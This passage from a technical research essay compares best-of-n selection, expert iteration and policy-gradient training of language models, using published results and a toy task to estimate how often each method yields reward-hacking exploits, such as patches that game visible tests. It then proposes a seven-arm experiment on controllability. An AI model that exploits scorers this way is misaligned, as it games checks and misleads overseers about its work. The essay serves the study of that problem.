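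The toy task illustrates this if we treat its three kinds of attempt as three options, each with a logit, the raw score from which a model computes its probabilities. Per unit of learning rate, the policy gradient raises the logit of honest successes by 0.175 and that of exploits by 0.035, and lowers that of failures by 0.21. Supervised learning on the passing attempts changes the same logits by 0.583, 0.117 and −0.7, which is 1/0.3 times as much in each case. Both methods raise the logit of honest successes five times as much as that of exploits, because honest successes are five times as common.

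The identity also holds across many prompts if the developer samples every prompt equally often and pools all the attempts that pass. Each prompt's share of the pool is then proportional to its pass rate, which is also its weight in the plain policy gradient.

### What separates the methods afterwards

After the first update, the kept attempts no longer come from the current model. A policy gradient needs attempts from the current model, so a developer who reuses old ones has to correct for the difference between the two models. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each attempt's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it.

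Ordinary supervised learning omits the ratio, so it optimizes a different objective. Its only optimum is a model that reproduces the kept set, with each solution in the same proportion. The policy gradient has many optima, because any model that always passes earns full reward.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the correction helps on mathematics problems. Their RAFT runs sampled new attempts in every iteration but made several updates from each batch. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain RAFT averaged 52.3% over three benchmarks, and RAFT++, a version with importance sampling and clipping, averaged 56.1%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 25.9% and 27.6%. Clipping limits how much the ratio can affect an update. Without clipping, importance sampling did worse than no correction, probably because a few attempts with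 extreme ratios dominated the updates.

Expert iteration also makes repeated passes over one data set, which policy-gradient training largely avoids. A model that sees the same few hundred solutions several times can learn their wording instead of a method that works on new problems.

The methods also weight prompts differently. Yao and colleagues average the gradient within each prompt before averaging over prompts, so a hard prompt with two kept attempts counts as much as an easy one with sixty. This update follows the gradient of the average log pass rate, because $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which for large groups multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The following table, derived from these formulas, gives the weight on $\nabla p$ for prompts of different difficulty.

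| Rule | 10% pass rate | 50% pass rate | 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, or all kept attempts pooled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with large groups | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| One kept attempt per prompt, from eight | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Average within each prompt | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Averaging within each prompt gives hard prompts the most weight, but it estimates their gradients from very few successes. Yao and colleagues therefore give each prompt its own sampling budget, based on how often its attempts pass and how large their gradients are. They report that RAFT converges two to four times faster with these budgets.

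### Baselines and failures

REINFORCE normally subtracts a baseline $b$ from each reward. If the attempts come from the current model and $b$ does not depend on the attempt in question, the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=b\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

With unlimited fresh samples, a developer who trains only on successes would make exactly the same update as one who trains only on failures. Raising the log-probability of successes gives an expected update of $\nabla p$, and lowering the log-probability of failures gives $-\nabla(1-p) = \nabla p$.

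The two differ in small batches, which are what real training uses. Suppose a model passes 97% of the time and all eight attempts in a batch pass. Without a baseline, the update raises the probability of all eight at full weight and lowers the probability of attempts that were not sampled, including other correct solutions. These changes cancel on average over many batches, but each batch moves the model towards whatever it sampled, and the next batch contains more of the same. With the group's average score as the baseline, eight passes produce no update. At a 97% pass rate, a baseline equal to the pass rate reduces the average squared weight on an attempt from 0.97 to 0.03, which makes the update much less noisy.

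In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of successes and failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight fresh attempts per problem. In some runs they updated the model only on the correct attempts, and in others only on the incorrect ones. They then measured pass@k, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts.

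| Training on the MATH problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on successes alone improved single attempts, but the trained model failed to solve some problems in 256 tries that the original model had solved. That loss matters to an operator who plans to run best-of-n on the trained model. Training on failures alone did slightly better on single attempts and caused no loss at 256 tries.

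Zhu and colleagues explain this at the level of tokens. An update on a successful attempt raises the probability of the token the model chose and lowers that of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. An update on a failed attempt lowers the probability of the chosen token and spreads the difference over the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Updates on failed attempts also stop when the model stops failing. Since the expected gradients are identical, the explanation depends on the batches being finite, as they were here.

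Failures help in this way only if the model already gives reasonable probability to better answers. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) tested failures-only training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Two small Qwen models solved less than 0.1% of the puzzles before training and 0% after. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly made other wrong answers more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same method performed close to GRPO.

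Xiong and colleagues found that training on prompts where every attempt fails does harm. They used rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same expected gradient direction as 1 and 0. But when every attempt fails, rewards of +1 and −1 make all of those attempts less likely, while 1 and 0 leave the model unchanged. With four attempts per prompt, as in their experiments, a prompt with a 5% pass rate produces only failures 81% of the time. Discarding the prompts on which all attempts failed gave the largest improvement over plain REINFORCE. They attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to this filtering, since GRPO gives such groups zero weight.

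This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives these groups zero weight, yet Xiong and colleagues report that this step alone did not raise the reward. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, found group baselines more helpful. They trained small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems and removed parts of GRPO one at a time. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.8% on English mathematics benchmarks before training and 30.9% after training on raw rewards. With the group baseline restored but no clipping, it scored 38.3%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. A well-chosen baseline is mathematically guaranteed to reduce noise, but how much any particular baseline helps depends on details that differ between these experiments.

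### The toy task with a pass/fail scorer

We can work out how these differences affect exploits in the toy task. The figures in this part are derived from a model with three logits and are not findings about real language models.

Of the base model's attempts, 25% are honest successes and 5% are exploits, so exploits make up 16.7% of the attempts that pass. If the model fits the kept set exactly, then after one round it always passes, and one in six of its attempts is an exploit. Every later round keeps all the attempts, so this share does not change. A scorer that ranks exploits first would instead make exploits more common with every round, as happens when rounds of best-of-n compound.

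Gradient ascent in small steps behaves differently, even though it also treats all passing attempts alike. For a success with current probability $\pi_i$, the gradient of the pass rate with respect to its logit is $\pi_i(1-p)$. The commoner success therefore rises faster. If $h$ and $e$ are the current probabilities of honest successes and exploits, their log-ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{e}=(h-e)(1-p).$$

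Two quantities stay constant along the path: the sum of the three logits $z$ and the difference $e^{-z_e}-e^{-z_h}$, where $z_e$ is the logit for exploits and $z_h$ the logit for honest successes. Together they determine the exploit share at every pass rate, which the right-hand column below shows. The middle column comes from numerically integrating supervised learning in small steps on one fixed set of kept samples.

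| Pass rate | Exploit share of successes if all successes grow by the same factor | Small steps on a fixed kept set | Small steps on fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 16.7% | about 13% | 12.4% |
| 88% | 16.7% | about 10% | 5.5% |
| 97% | 16.7% | about 15% | 2.8% |

Training on a fixed set at first acts like the policy gradient, reducing the share of successes that are exploits. But the set still contains one exploit for every five honest successes, and continued training brings the model back to that ratio. With fresh attempts, each new batch reflects the reduced share of exploits, so the share keeps falling. At an 88% pass rate, exploits make up 4.8% of all attempts when training on fresh attempts, compared with 14.7% if exploits and honest successes had grown at the same rate.

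This difference comes from the path that gradient ascent takes, not from the objective. The ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps exploits at 16.7% of successes, because every passing attempt has the same reward. The drift also does not depend on which successes are honest. If the base model produced exploits 25% of the time and honest successes 5%, exploits would grow from 83.3% of successes to 94.5% at an 88% pass rate and 97.2% at a 97% pass rate.

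Which kind of success is more common depends on how the model represents its attempts. Suppose fifty different honest solutions each have a probability of 0.5%, and a single exploit, such as a patch that returns one memorised value, has a probability of 5%. Honest successes still outnumber exploits by five to one, but the exploit is ten times as likely as any individual honest solution. If each solution has its own logit and the failures share one, exploits rise from a sixth of successes to about a quarter by the time the pass rate reaches 88%. Real models only partly separate solutions, since different solutions share many tokens and all of them share weights. The calculation shows that gradient training on fresh samples can change the exploit share even when the scorer has no preference for exploits or honest solutions, but not whether the share would rise or fall on a real task.

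### A controlled comparison

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, gave RFT and GRPO the same prompts and scorer and compared how much the model learned from each. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained through a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. Each problem requires filtering and transforming a range of integers in several steps to get a single number, such as a count or a median. A program can check every answer exactly.

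Chaudhry used three sets of training prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard. The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set on which the base model's eight attempts included both successes and failures. GRPO can learn only from prompts with both, because a group of attempts with identical scores produces no gradient. If GRPO's advantage came from ignoring the uninformative prompts, RFT on the curated set should have gained most of that advantage.

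For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 attempts per prompt from the base model and trained on the correct ones for several passes. He chose the learning rate and number of passes for each prompt set by searching over nine combinations. GRPO ran for 300 steps with one untuned recipe, drawing eight attempts at each of eight prompts per step. Both methods had 19,200 attempts on the easy and mixed sets. Every main condition ran with three random seeds.

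| Training | Test accuracy, most likely answer | Test accuracy, sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| RFT, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% |
| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% |
| Iterated RFT, curated prompts | 70.1% | 58.5% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% |
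| GRPO rewarded only for format (one seed) | 63.7% | 60.3% |

On the most likely answer, GRPO led by 10.9 points on the curated prompts, 8.4 on the easy ones and 9.2 on the mixed ones. Before any training, Chaudhry had registered the curated comparison and its criterion for success, which required the gap to exceed twice the variation between seeds and keep its sign on a harder test set. The gap met both conditions. The easy and mixed comparisons agree with the prediction but are weaker tests of it, because Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results.

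RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed set, contrary to the registered prediction. This is weak evidence that curation hurts, because re-running the same model on another machine could change the test score by up to 2.3 points. But it counts against the idea that RFT needed only a suitable selection of prompts.

Chaudhry then tried iterated RFT, a form of expert iteration, with three rounds on the curated prompts and 64 attempts per prompt in each round. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The gain may not come entirely from fresher attempts, because iterated RFT also took more training steps and used more kept examples than a single round. The gain is also only slightly larger than the variation between machines. The remaining 7.7 points reflect the combined effect of everything else GRPO did differently. It used failed attempts, compared attempts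 within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times, had a higher learning rate and drew more attempts.

Some features of the design favoured GRPO. On the curated set, GRPO sampled 19,200 attempts and RFT 14,016, although the registration specified equal budgets. The extra attempts probably explain little of the result, because the gaps between the methods were similar on the other two sets, where the budgets were equal. RFT also kept every correct attempt, with no limit per prompt, which filled its training set with easy problems. In the mixed condition, only 595 of the 7,961 attempts it kept came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gains.

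At the first step, the plain policy gradient has the same imbalance as RFT, because by the gradient identity both weight each prompt in proportion to its successes. But the imbalance lasts in RFT, where a problem that the base model solves once in twenty attempts supplies about ten examples, and still only those ten after the model has learned to solve it half the time. By then, GRPO would be finding successes in half of its new attempts. GRPO also stops learning from problems it has mastered: on the mixed prompts, the share of groups with identical scores rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25.

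GRPO also produced longer answers, and more of them reached the length limit and scored zero. Even if every truncated RFT answer had been right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the main test. On the harder test set, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, too many for Chaudhry to draw a conclusion.

RFT appears to improve sampled accuracy by about ten points over the base model, but a GRPO run rewarded only for stating a complete answer improved it by nearly eighteen. RFT may therefore have taught the model mostly to finish its answers properly. None of the main conditions raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which was already 98.0% for the base model, so even GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

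### Why other studies find a smaller gap

Xiong and colleagues found hardly any difference between training on successes, as RAFT and RAFT++ do, and training with GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO averaged 56.3%, 0.2 points above RAFT++, and plain RAFT nearly equalled PPO's 52.5%. On the Llama model, RAFT++ scored between PPO's 26.9% and GRPO's 28.4%.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first hundred iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown came as the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, settled at a low level. When Xiong and colleagues allowed larger increases in probability before clipping, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training. This suggests that training on failed outputs helps partly by preserving variety, and that a developer who discards them can preserve some variety by other means.

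Samineni and colleagues argue from the algebra that GRPO is a form of filtered supervised training. A typical scorer assigns one score to a whole answer, and GRPO spreads it evenly over the tokens. Without the KL penalty, and as long as the probability ratios stay within the clipping range, the update raises the likelihood of correct attempts and lowers that of incorrect ones, with weights that depend only on the pass rate. Calling this supervised learning stretches the term, since ordinary supervised learning doesn't train on examples to make them less likely. The argument therefore doesn't show that training on successes alone is equivalent to GRPO.

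Their experiments support this. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, GRPO scored 78.2%, training on successes and failures with equal weights 76.4%, and training on successes alone 75.0%. On Countdown the same methods scored 71.4%, 65.9% and 53.6%, so including failures with equal weights added about twelve points. But the ranking was not consistent across models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, training on successes alone scored 44.0% and GRPO 37.7%, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the methods were within about two points of one another.

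On Countdown, wrong answers also grew much longer under both methods that used failures, but not under successes-only training. GRPO's original loss divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its number of tokens, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token. An experimenter who counted length as an off-target change could mistake this effect of the loss for a general effect of policy gradients.

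Much of the disagreement between Chaudhry's result and the smaller gaps elsewhere may come from differences in how often the developer replaces old samples and how many different prompts there are.

| Comparison | Training prompts | Fresh attempts | GRPO's lead over training on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B, RAFT++ | about 860,000 | Every iteration | 0.2 points |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B, plain RAFT | about 860,000 | Every iteration | 4.0 points |
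| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, MATH | 7,500 | Every batch | 2.2 points |
| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 7,500 | From the current model throughout | 3.3 points |
| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 8,000 | From the current model throughout | 17.9 points |
| Chaudhry, iterated RFT, curated prompts | 73 | Three rounds | 7.7 points |
| Chaudhry, single-round RFT, curated prompts | 73 | Once | 10.9 points |

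With 860,000 problems and 1,024 per iteration, Xiong and colleagues could train for more than 800 iterations before having to repeat a problem, so their model had little opportunity to memorise particular solutions. In Chaudhry's easy condition, which had 100 problems, RFT trained for eight passes on 13,834 kept attempts from the original model, so each problem appeared over a thousand times on average. GRPO also returned to each problem about 24 times, but it sampled eight new attempts each time. Fresh attempts therefore matter most when there are few prompts. They may also affect what a model forgets, which is separate from how well it learns the task.

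The studies in the table also differ in task, model and tuning, so comparing them can't confirm this account. Countdown is the clearest exception, with thousands of prompts and current attempts but the largest gap. Its base model almost never succeeded, so the few early successes may have had too much influence on what the model learned when nothing discouraged its errors. A direct test would rerun RFT on Chaudhry's 73 prompts with samples refreshed after every update and nothing else changed. Chaudhry did not run this test, and so presents the result as compatible with the studies that found small gaps.

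Model size may matter as well. When Carrino and colleagues trained on the best answer to each prompt, their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended only 1.3 points behind GRPO on English mathematics. The 0.5-billion-parameter model collapsed within twenty steps into very short answers and averaged 8.7%, against 25.6% for GRPO and 19.8% before training. Carrino and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the reward collapsed too, so the model had not found a way to score well with short answers. One possible cause is the selection rule, which trains the model on the best of eight answers to a prompt even when all eight are wrong. A rule that keeps only correct answers would have skipped those prompts.

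### Methods that cannot reach the same reward

These gaps limit any comparison of control at matched reward. In Chaudhry's experiment, the best average score for a final model trained with any form of RFT was 70.1%, below the worst for GRPO, which was 74.3%.

Stopping GRPO early, at about 70%, would match the scores. But 70% is less than three points above the untrained model, so neither method would have changed measured performance much. Finding that both were equally easy to control would then mean little. Matching on sampled accuracy allows a wider range, up to the 58.5% that iterated RFT reached. But the run with rewards only for format reached 60.3%, so two models matched in this range might have learned only how to finish an answer.

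The alternative is to strengthen training on successes with more prompts, more frequent sampling and corrections for old samples. RAFT++ shows that this can work, since it came within a fraction of a point of GRPO while still training only on successes. But each of these changes makes expert iteration more like policy-gradient training. By the time the scores match, the two methods may differ in little except whether failures affect the weights. Plain RAFT and PPO may be a more useful comparison, because they scored nearly the same in those experiments and plain RAFT uses no importance sampling or clipping.

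## How can an experiment separate selection from unchanged weights?

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by using one base model, one scorer and one set of prompts in seven ways. These differ in whether they change the weights and in how they turn scores into behaviour. A limited search found no published study that compares selection with frozen weights, a distilled copy of that selection and policy-gradient training on a measure of safety. This design is therefore a proposal based on how the methods work, and it borrows techniques from studies that cover parts of it.

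### The seven arms

| Arm | Procedure | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frozen best-of-n | At every use, draw n attempts from the base model and return the highest-scoring one | Unchanged |
| B. Distillation | Train the base model to produce A's winners in a single attempt | Changed |
| C. Expert iteration | Run k rounds of best-of-m and training, with $m^k=n$ | Changed |
| D. On-policy successes | After each batch of fresh attempts, train on the ones that passed | Changed |
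| E. Policy gradient | Train on every fresh attempt, failures included | Changed |
| F. Frozen reweighting | Draw attempts from the base model and favour those with higher exponentiated reward | Unchanged |
| G. Copy of E | Train a fresh copy of the base model on E's outputs | Changed |

Coding tasks would suit the experiment, because one set of tests can supply the score and a hidden set can supply the gold measure. The base model should exploit the visible tests in perhaps 1% to 10% of its attempts. If it almost never did, frozen selection would look safe only because there were so few exploits to select. Gradient training might still discover these rare exploits, and experimenters should count them separately because they are a real difference between the methods.

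Two rounds of best-of-8 or three of best-of-4 give C the same nominal strength as best-of-64, by the rule for repeated rounds. Training does not fit the winners perfectly, so the experimenter should also measure the strength C reached. Since best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), a model with win rate w has an effective n of w/(1 − w). If two rounds of best-of-8 end with a win rate of 95%, the effective n is 19 and the fair comparison is with best-of-19. This works only if C keeps one winner per prompt. A filter that keeps every passing attempt has no equivalent n, because a model that fitted the kept set perfectly would never fail.

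F is the least familiar arm. Without training anything, it approximates the ideal solution of KL-penalised training, the base distribution reweighted by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study two ways of doing this. In soft best-of-n, the operator draws n attempts and picks one at random, with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}$$

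for attempt i. As β shrinks, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. Soft best-of-n reaches the ideal solution only with many draws. In the toy task with a pass/fail scorer, β = 0.35 implies a pass rate of 88%, but soft best-of-8 reaches only 81%, and soft best-of-64 comes within half a point. With such a scorer there is also an exact method. The operator draws attempts one at a time, returns any that pass, and returns a failure with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about one in 17. This takes about three draws on average.

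The other way, best-of-Poisson, is best-of-n with n set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above that of the ideal solution with the same expected reward. The experimenter can make the rewards uniform by replacing them with their quantiles, but then E must train on quantiles too, or the two arms will have different targets.

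F is a control here and should not be expected to prevent exploits. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection from 75 candidates on 60 cases, running each case ten times. No single β gave both the highest number of safely completed tasks and the lowest number of episodes with a constraint violation under every type of scorer error.

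### What each comparison changes

A and B use the same selection but differ in where it is stored. The experiment needs two versions of B. One is trained by plain imitation of winners and should be compared with E. The other is trained by a closer-fitting method, which may include a policy gradient, and should be compared with A.

B and E both have new weights, and neither needs a scorer when used, so they differ only in how they were optimised. That difference has several parts, which C and D help to separate. C uses the same amount of selection as B but splits it into rounds. D generates fresh attempts after every update, whereas C does so once per round. D and E should use the same KL penalty, so that the main remaining difference is whether failures affect the weights.

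G tests whether training on E's outputs is enough to reproduce E's behaviour, or whether the behaviour also depends on how E was trained. To make G, the experimenter samples from the finished E and trains a fresh base model on the outputs by supervised learning. The experimenter leaves failures in, because filtering them out would add another selection step. If G is as hard to control as E, the outputs are enough to pass the problem on. If G is easier to control at the same reward, E's training left something in the weights that its outputs do not transmit. G and the plain version of B both start from the base model and learn by imitation, so with equal amounts of data they differ only in which system wrote the examples. The gap between B and E is then the sum of two measurable parts, from B to G and from G to E.

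Existing versions of G use different training data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a copy on the outputs of a finished reinforcement-learning model and found that the copy matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) used data generated during the reinforcement-learning run. The finished model is the better source for this experiment, because data from the run include attempts from early in training, and a copy trained on them imitates a mixture of past models.

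### The two-by-two comparison

Arms A, B, E and F form a two-by-two design that varies the target distribution and the state of the weights. We can use the toy task to calculate the share of all returned attempts that are exploits in each arm, assuming that the scorer only passes or fails attempts, best-of-n breaks ties at random, and every arm has a pass rate of 88%, which A reaches at n = 6. The figure for E comes from the earlier calculation of small gradient steps on fresh attempts with no KL penalty.

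| | Weights unchanged | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n target | A: 14.7% | B, with a perfect fit: 14.7% |
| Exponentiated-reward target | F: 14.7% | E: 4.8% |

Averaging the columns would give an estimated five-point reduction in exploits from changing the weights, although B shows no reduction. The analysis therefore also needs the interaction, (E − F) − (B − A), which accounts for the whole effect here. It measures whether storing behaviour in the weights matters more for one target than for the other.

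The direction of the effect depends on the base model. If that model produced exploits 25% of the time and honest successes 5% of the time, A, B and F would all return exploits in 73.5% of attempts and E in about 83%. In a sense, selection would then give better control than policy gradients. The best-of-n target does not explain the difference, because F aims at the target of KL-penalised training and does as well as A. The extra exploits in E would come from the path that gradient training took.

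It is uncertain whether real training follows such a path. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. In the toy task, exploits would still make up one in six of that policy's successes, as in F, whereas small steps on the logits drive the share towards zero. The proof treats training as a series of exact projections from one distribution to another, which may explain the disagreement. The gap between E and F would show which description better fits a language model.

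The KL penalty also affects this gap. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that the ideal solution keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions, while on-policy training tends to concentrate on fewer of them. In a small simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both regions for any penalty above zero. E should therefore have a KL penalty with the same β as F, and the experimenter should report how far E was from convergence when training stopped.

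### Reading the outcomes

| Result at equal proxy reward | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| A and B are equally controllable, and both more so than E | Selection |
| A is more controllable than B, and B is no better than E | Unchanged weights |
| B falls between A and E | Both |
| E is as controllable as A | Neither |
| B is less controllable than E | Imitating old winners does damage of its own; C and D should show whether fresh samples repair it |

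The experimenter has to fill in this table once for each of the five parts of controllability, because selection could explain why exploits are rare while unchanged weights explain why mistakes are easy to undo.

Two rows depend on a claim that two arms are equal, which takes more data to support than a claim that they differ. Suppose exploits make up 5% of A's attempts. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a fall to 3% in another arm takes about 1,500 independent attempts per arm, while showing that two arms with the same 5% rate differ by less than one percentage point takes about 8,100. An experiment with 500 attempts per arm would probably find no significant difference between A and B even if B had noticeably more exploits, and this result could be mistaken for support for selection. The experimenter should choose the largest difference that counts as equal before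 seeing any results.

### Matching the arms

Proxy reward comes first, measured on held-out prompts with the same scorer for every arm. For A, one large pool of stored attempts can cover every value of n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, average over all the subsets of size n that the pool contains, which they can do without listing them. If the pool holds M attempts with no tied scores, the attempt ranked k-th from the bottom wins in a share

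$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{n}$$

of the subsets. In a pool of 16 with n = 4, the top attempt gets a weight of 25% and the second a weight of 20%. Applying these weights to gold reward, length or exploit labels gives an unbiased estimate of what best-of-4 would return. The estimates become noisy as n approaches M, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest n. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers for each of 1,319 mathematics problems.

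Obtaining gold labels for a whole pool may be impractical, for instance when a person has to read each patch. The full version of this estimator needs only one labelled attempt per prompt. A model predicts the gold rewards of the other attempts, and the labelled attempt corrects the model's errors on average. If the experimenter tries many values of n and then picks one, the confidence intervals have to account for that search, and Schweisthal and colleagues provide intervals that do.

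Trained arms seldom match the target reward exactly, so the experimenter saves checkpoints and interpolates between them. Suppose one checkpoint passes 78% of the time, the next passes 83%, and the target is 80%. Sending 60% of requests to the first and 40% to the second would give a pass rate of 80%, and the exploit rate would be the same weighted average of the two checkpoints' exploit rates. Linear interpolation therefore describes a system that someone could run. KL divergence does not average this way, so the experimenter has to measure it separately on the mixture.

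No similar method works past the last checkpoint. If an arm never reaches the target reward, the experimenter should lower the target for all arms and report results at several levels. If the lower target would be close to the base model's reward, the experimenter should strengthen the weak arm instead.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method with different settings and plotted each method's Pareto frontier, the best performance on old tasks for each level of performance on the new one. This shows the whole trade-off, so they didn't have to choose a single target. But a frontier keeps only the best runs, so it can reflect luck, and a method with more runs has more chances to get a lucky one. Each arm should have the same number of runs, and the experimenter should choose settings by proxy reward alone.

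At the matched reward, the experimenter should also report KL divergence, the number of attempts sampled, the tokens used in training and the computation needed at inference. KL cannot replace reward as the basis for matching, because *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* found large changes in answer length that estimated KL did not reflect. KL also depends on implementation details within a single arm. In the *BOND* experiments on Gemma 7B, moving the anchor a little at every step gave the same reward as moving it every 50 steps, but with clearly lower KL.

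*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes best-of-n as using extra computation when the model is used, since the weights stay the same, and accepts comparisons with PPO only in some contexts, such as measuring KL. Distilling best-of-64 on 100,000 prompts takes 6.4 million attempts before anyone uses the model. Best-of-64 with frozen weights draws 63 extra attempts at every use, so its extra sampling exceeds that total after about 102,000 uses. Equalising total computation would therefore require a guess at how often people will use the system, so it is better to report the computation before use and the computation per use separately.

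### The scorer at use, and change by construction

If A has fewer exploits than B, the reason may be that A still uses its scorer at deployment, rather than that its weights are unchanged. To find out, the experimenter can test each trained arm with and without the same scorer as a pass-or-fail gate. If B with the gate is as controllable as A, an operator can get most of A's benefit by running the scorer alongside a trained model.

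A also causes no off-target change on prompts where the operator switches selection off. This is an advantage, but it belongs in the results as a property of the design, separate from the measured effects. Two further conditions make the comparison fairer. In one, the operator leaves A's scorer on for unrelated prompts, where a preference for long answers could still do harm. In the other, a router sends only coding prompts to the trained model and everything else to the base model. Routing protects B and E from off-target damage much as switching selection off protects A, although a router can misclassify a prompt.

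### Imperfect distillation

B will never copy A exactly, and a poor copy could behave badly for reasons unrelated to where the selection is stored. One way to check for this is to train B on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 winners. If the gap in control between A and B shrinks steadily as B's scores approach the best-of-n distribution, poor imitation probably causes most of the gap. If the gap stays the same as the fit improves, that is better evidence that storing the selection in the weights matters.

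A second check is to distil best-of-1 by training the base model on a random sample of its own attempts, with no selection. Ideally, this would leave the model unchanged. In practice, the training set is finite and reused several times, so some behaviour will shift. Those shifts measure the damage done by training itself. If best-of-1 distillation makes behaviour as hard to predict as best-of-64 distillation does, selection is not the cause. This control takes little extra work because the experimenter has already sampled the attempts for A.

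### The adapter control

Reversibility, which seems to be the clearest advantage of unchanged weights, is also possible with trained models. If training changes only an adapter such as LoRA, removing the adapter restores the base model, and an operator can choose whether to use it for each request. The experiment should therefore include two versions each of B and E, one with full training and one with an adapter, all at the same proxy reward.

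"Unchanged weights" can mean that the base model is intact or that no weights store the new behaviour. An adapter has only the first property, and only A and F have the second. If an adapter version of B is as controllable as A, operators need an intact base model that they can easily restore, but they can still use training. If A is still more controllable, storing the behaviour in weights makes it harder to control, whether those weights are in the base model or an adapter.

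Removing the adapter should undo everything as well as frozen selection does, but, like going back to a saved copy, it cannot undo one habit and keep the rest. In C, the developer could train a separate adapter in each round and return to round two if something went wrong in round three. The developer could not remove round two alone, because round three was trained on top of it.

Adapters also restrict how far training can move the model, so they may reduce off-target change by themselves. If only B used an adapter and only E used full training, a difference between them could come from either the method or the restriction. Both arms therefore need an adapter version and a full-training version.

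### Measurements and registered predictions

The predictions below follow from how the methods work. Experimenters should register their own versions before collecting results, so that they can tell when a result contradicts what they expected.

| Part of control | Measurement | Prediction to register |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at equal proxy reward | Hidden-test results and the share of exploits, judged by people who don't know the arm | A and F agree; E differs in favour of whichever kind of success is more common in the base model |
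| Off-target change | Unrelated benchmarks, answer length and variety of solutions, with the scorer off | None for A and F; more for B than for D |
| Whether inspection predicts behaviour | Readers study 200 attempts per arm, then forecast the rates of ten behaviours on new prompts | Smallest errors for A; larger errors for C than for B |
| Whether a veto lasts | Remove every example of one harmless, easily detected habit, then count it on new prompts | In A, the base rate returns when the veto ends; in B, the habit becomes rarer but does not vanish |
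| Cost of undoing a change | Give each arm the same budget to remove one exploit, and record the cost and the gold reward lost | Cheapest for A; adapters help only with undoing everything |

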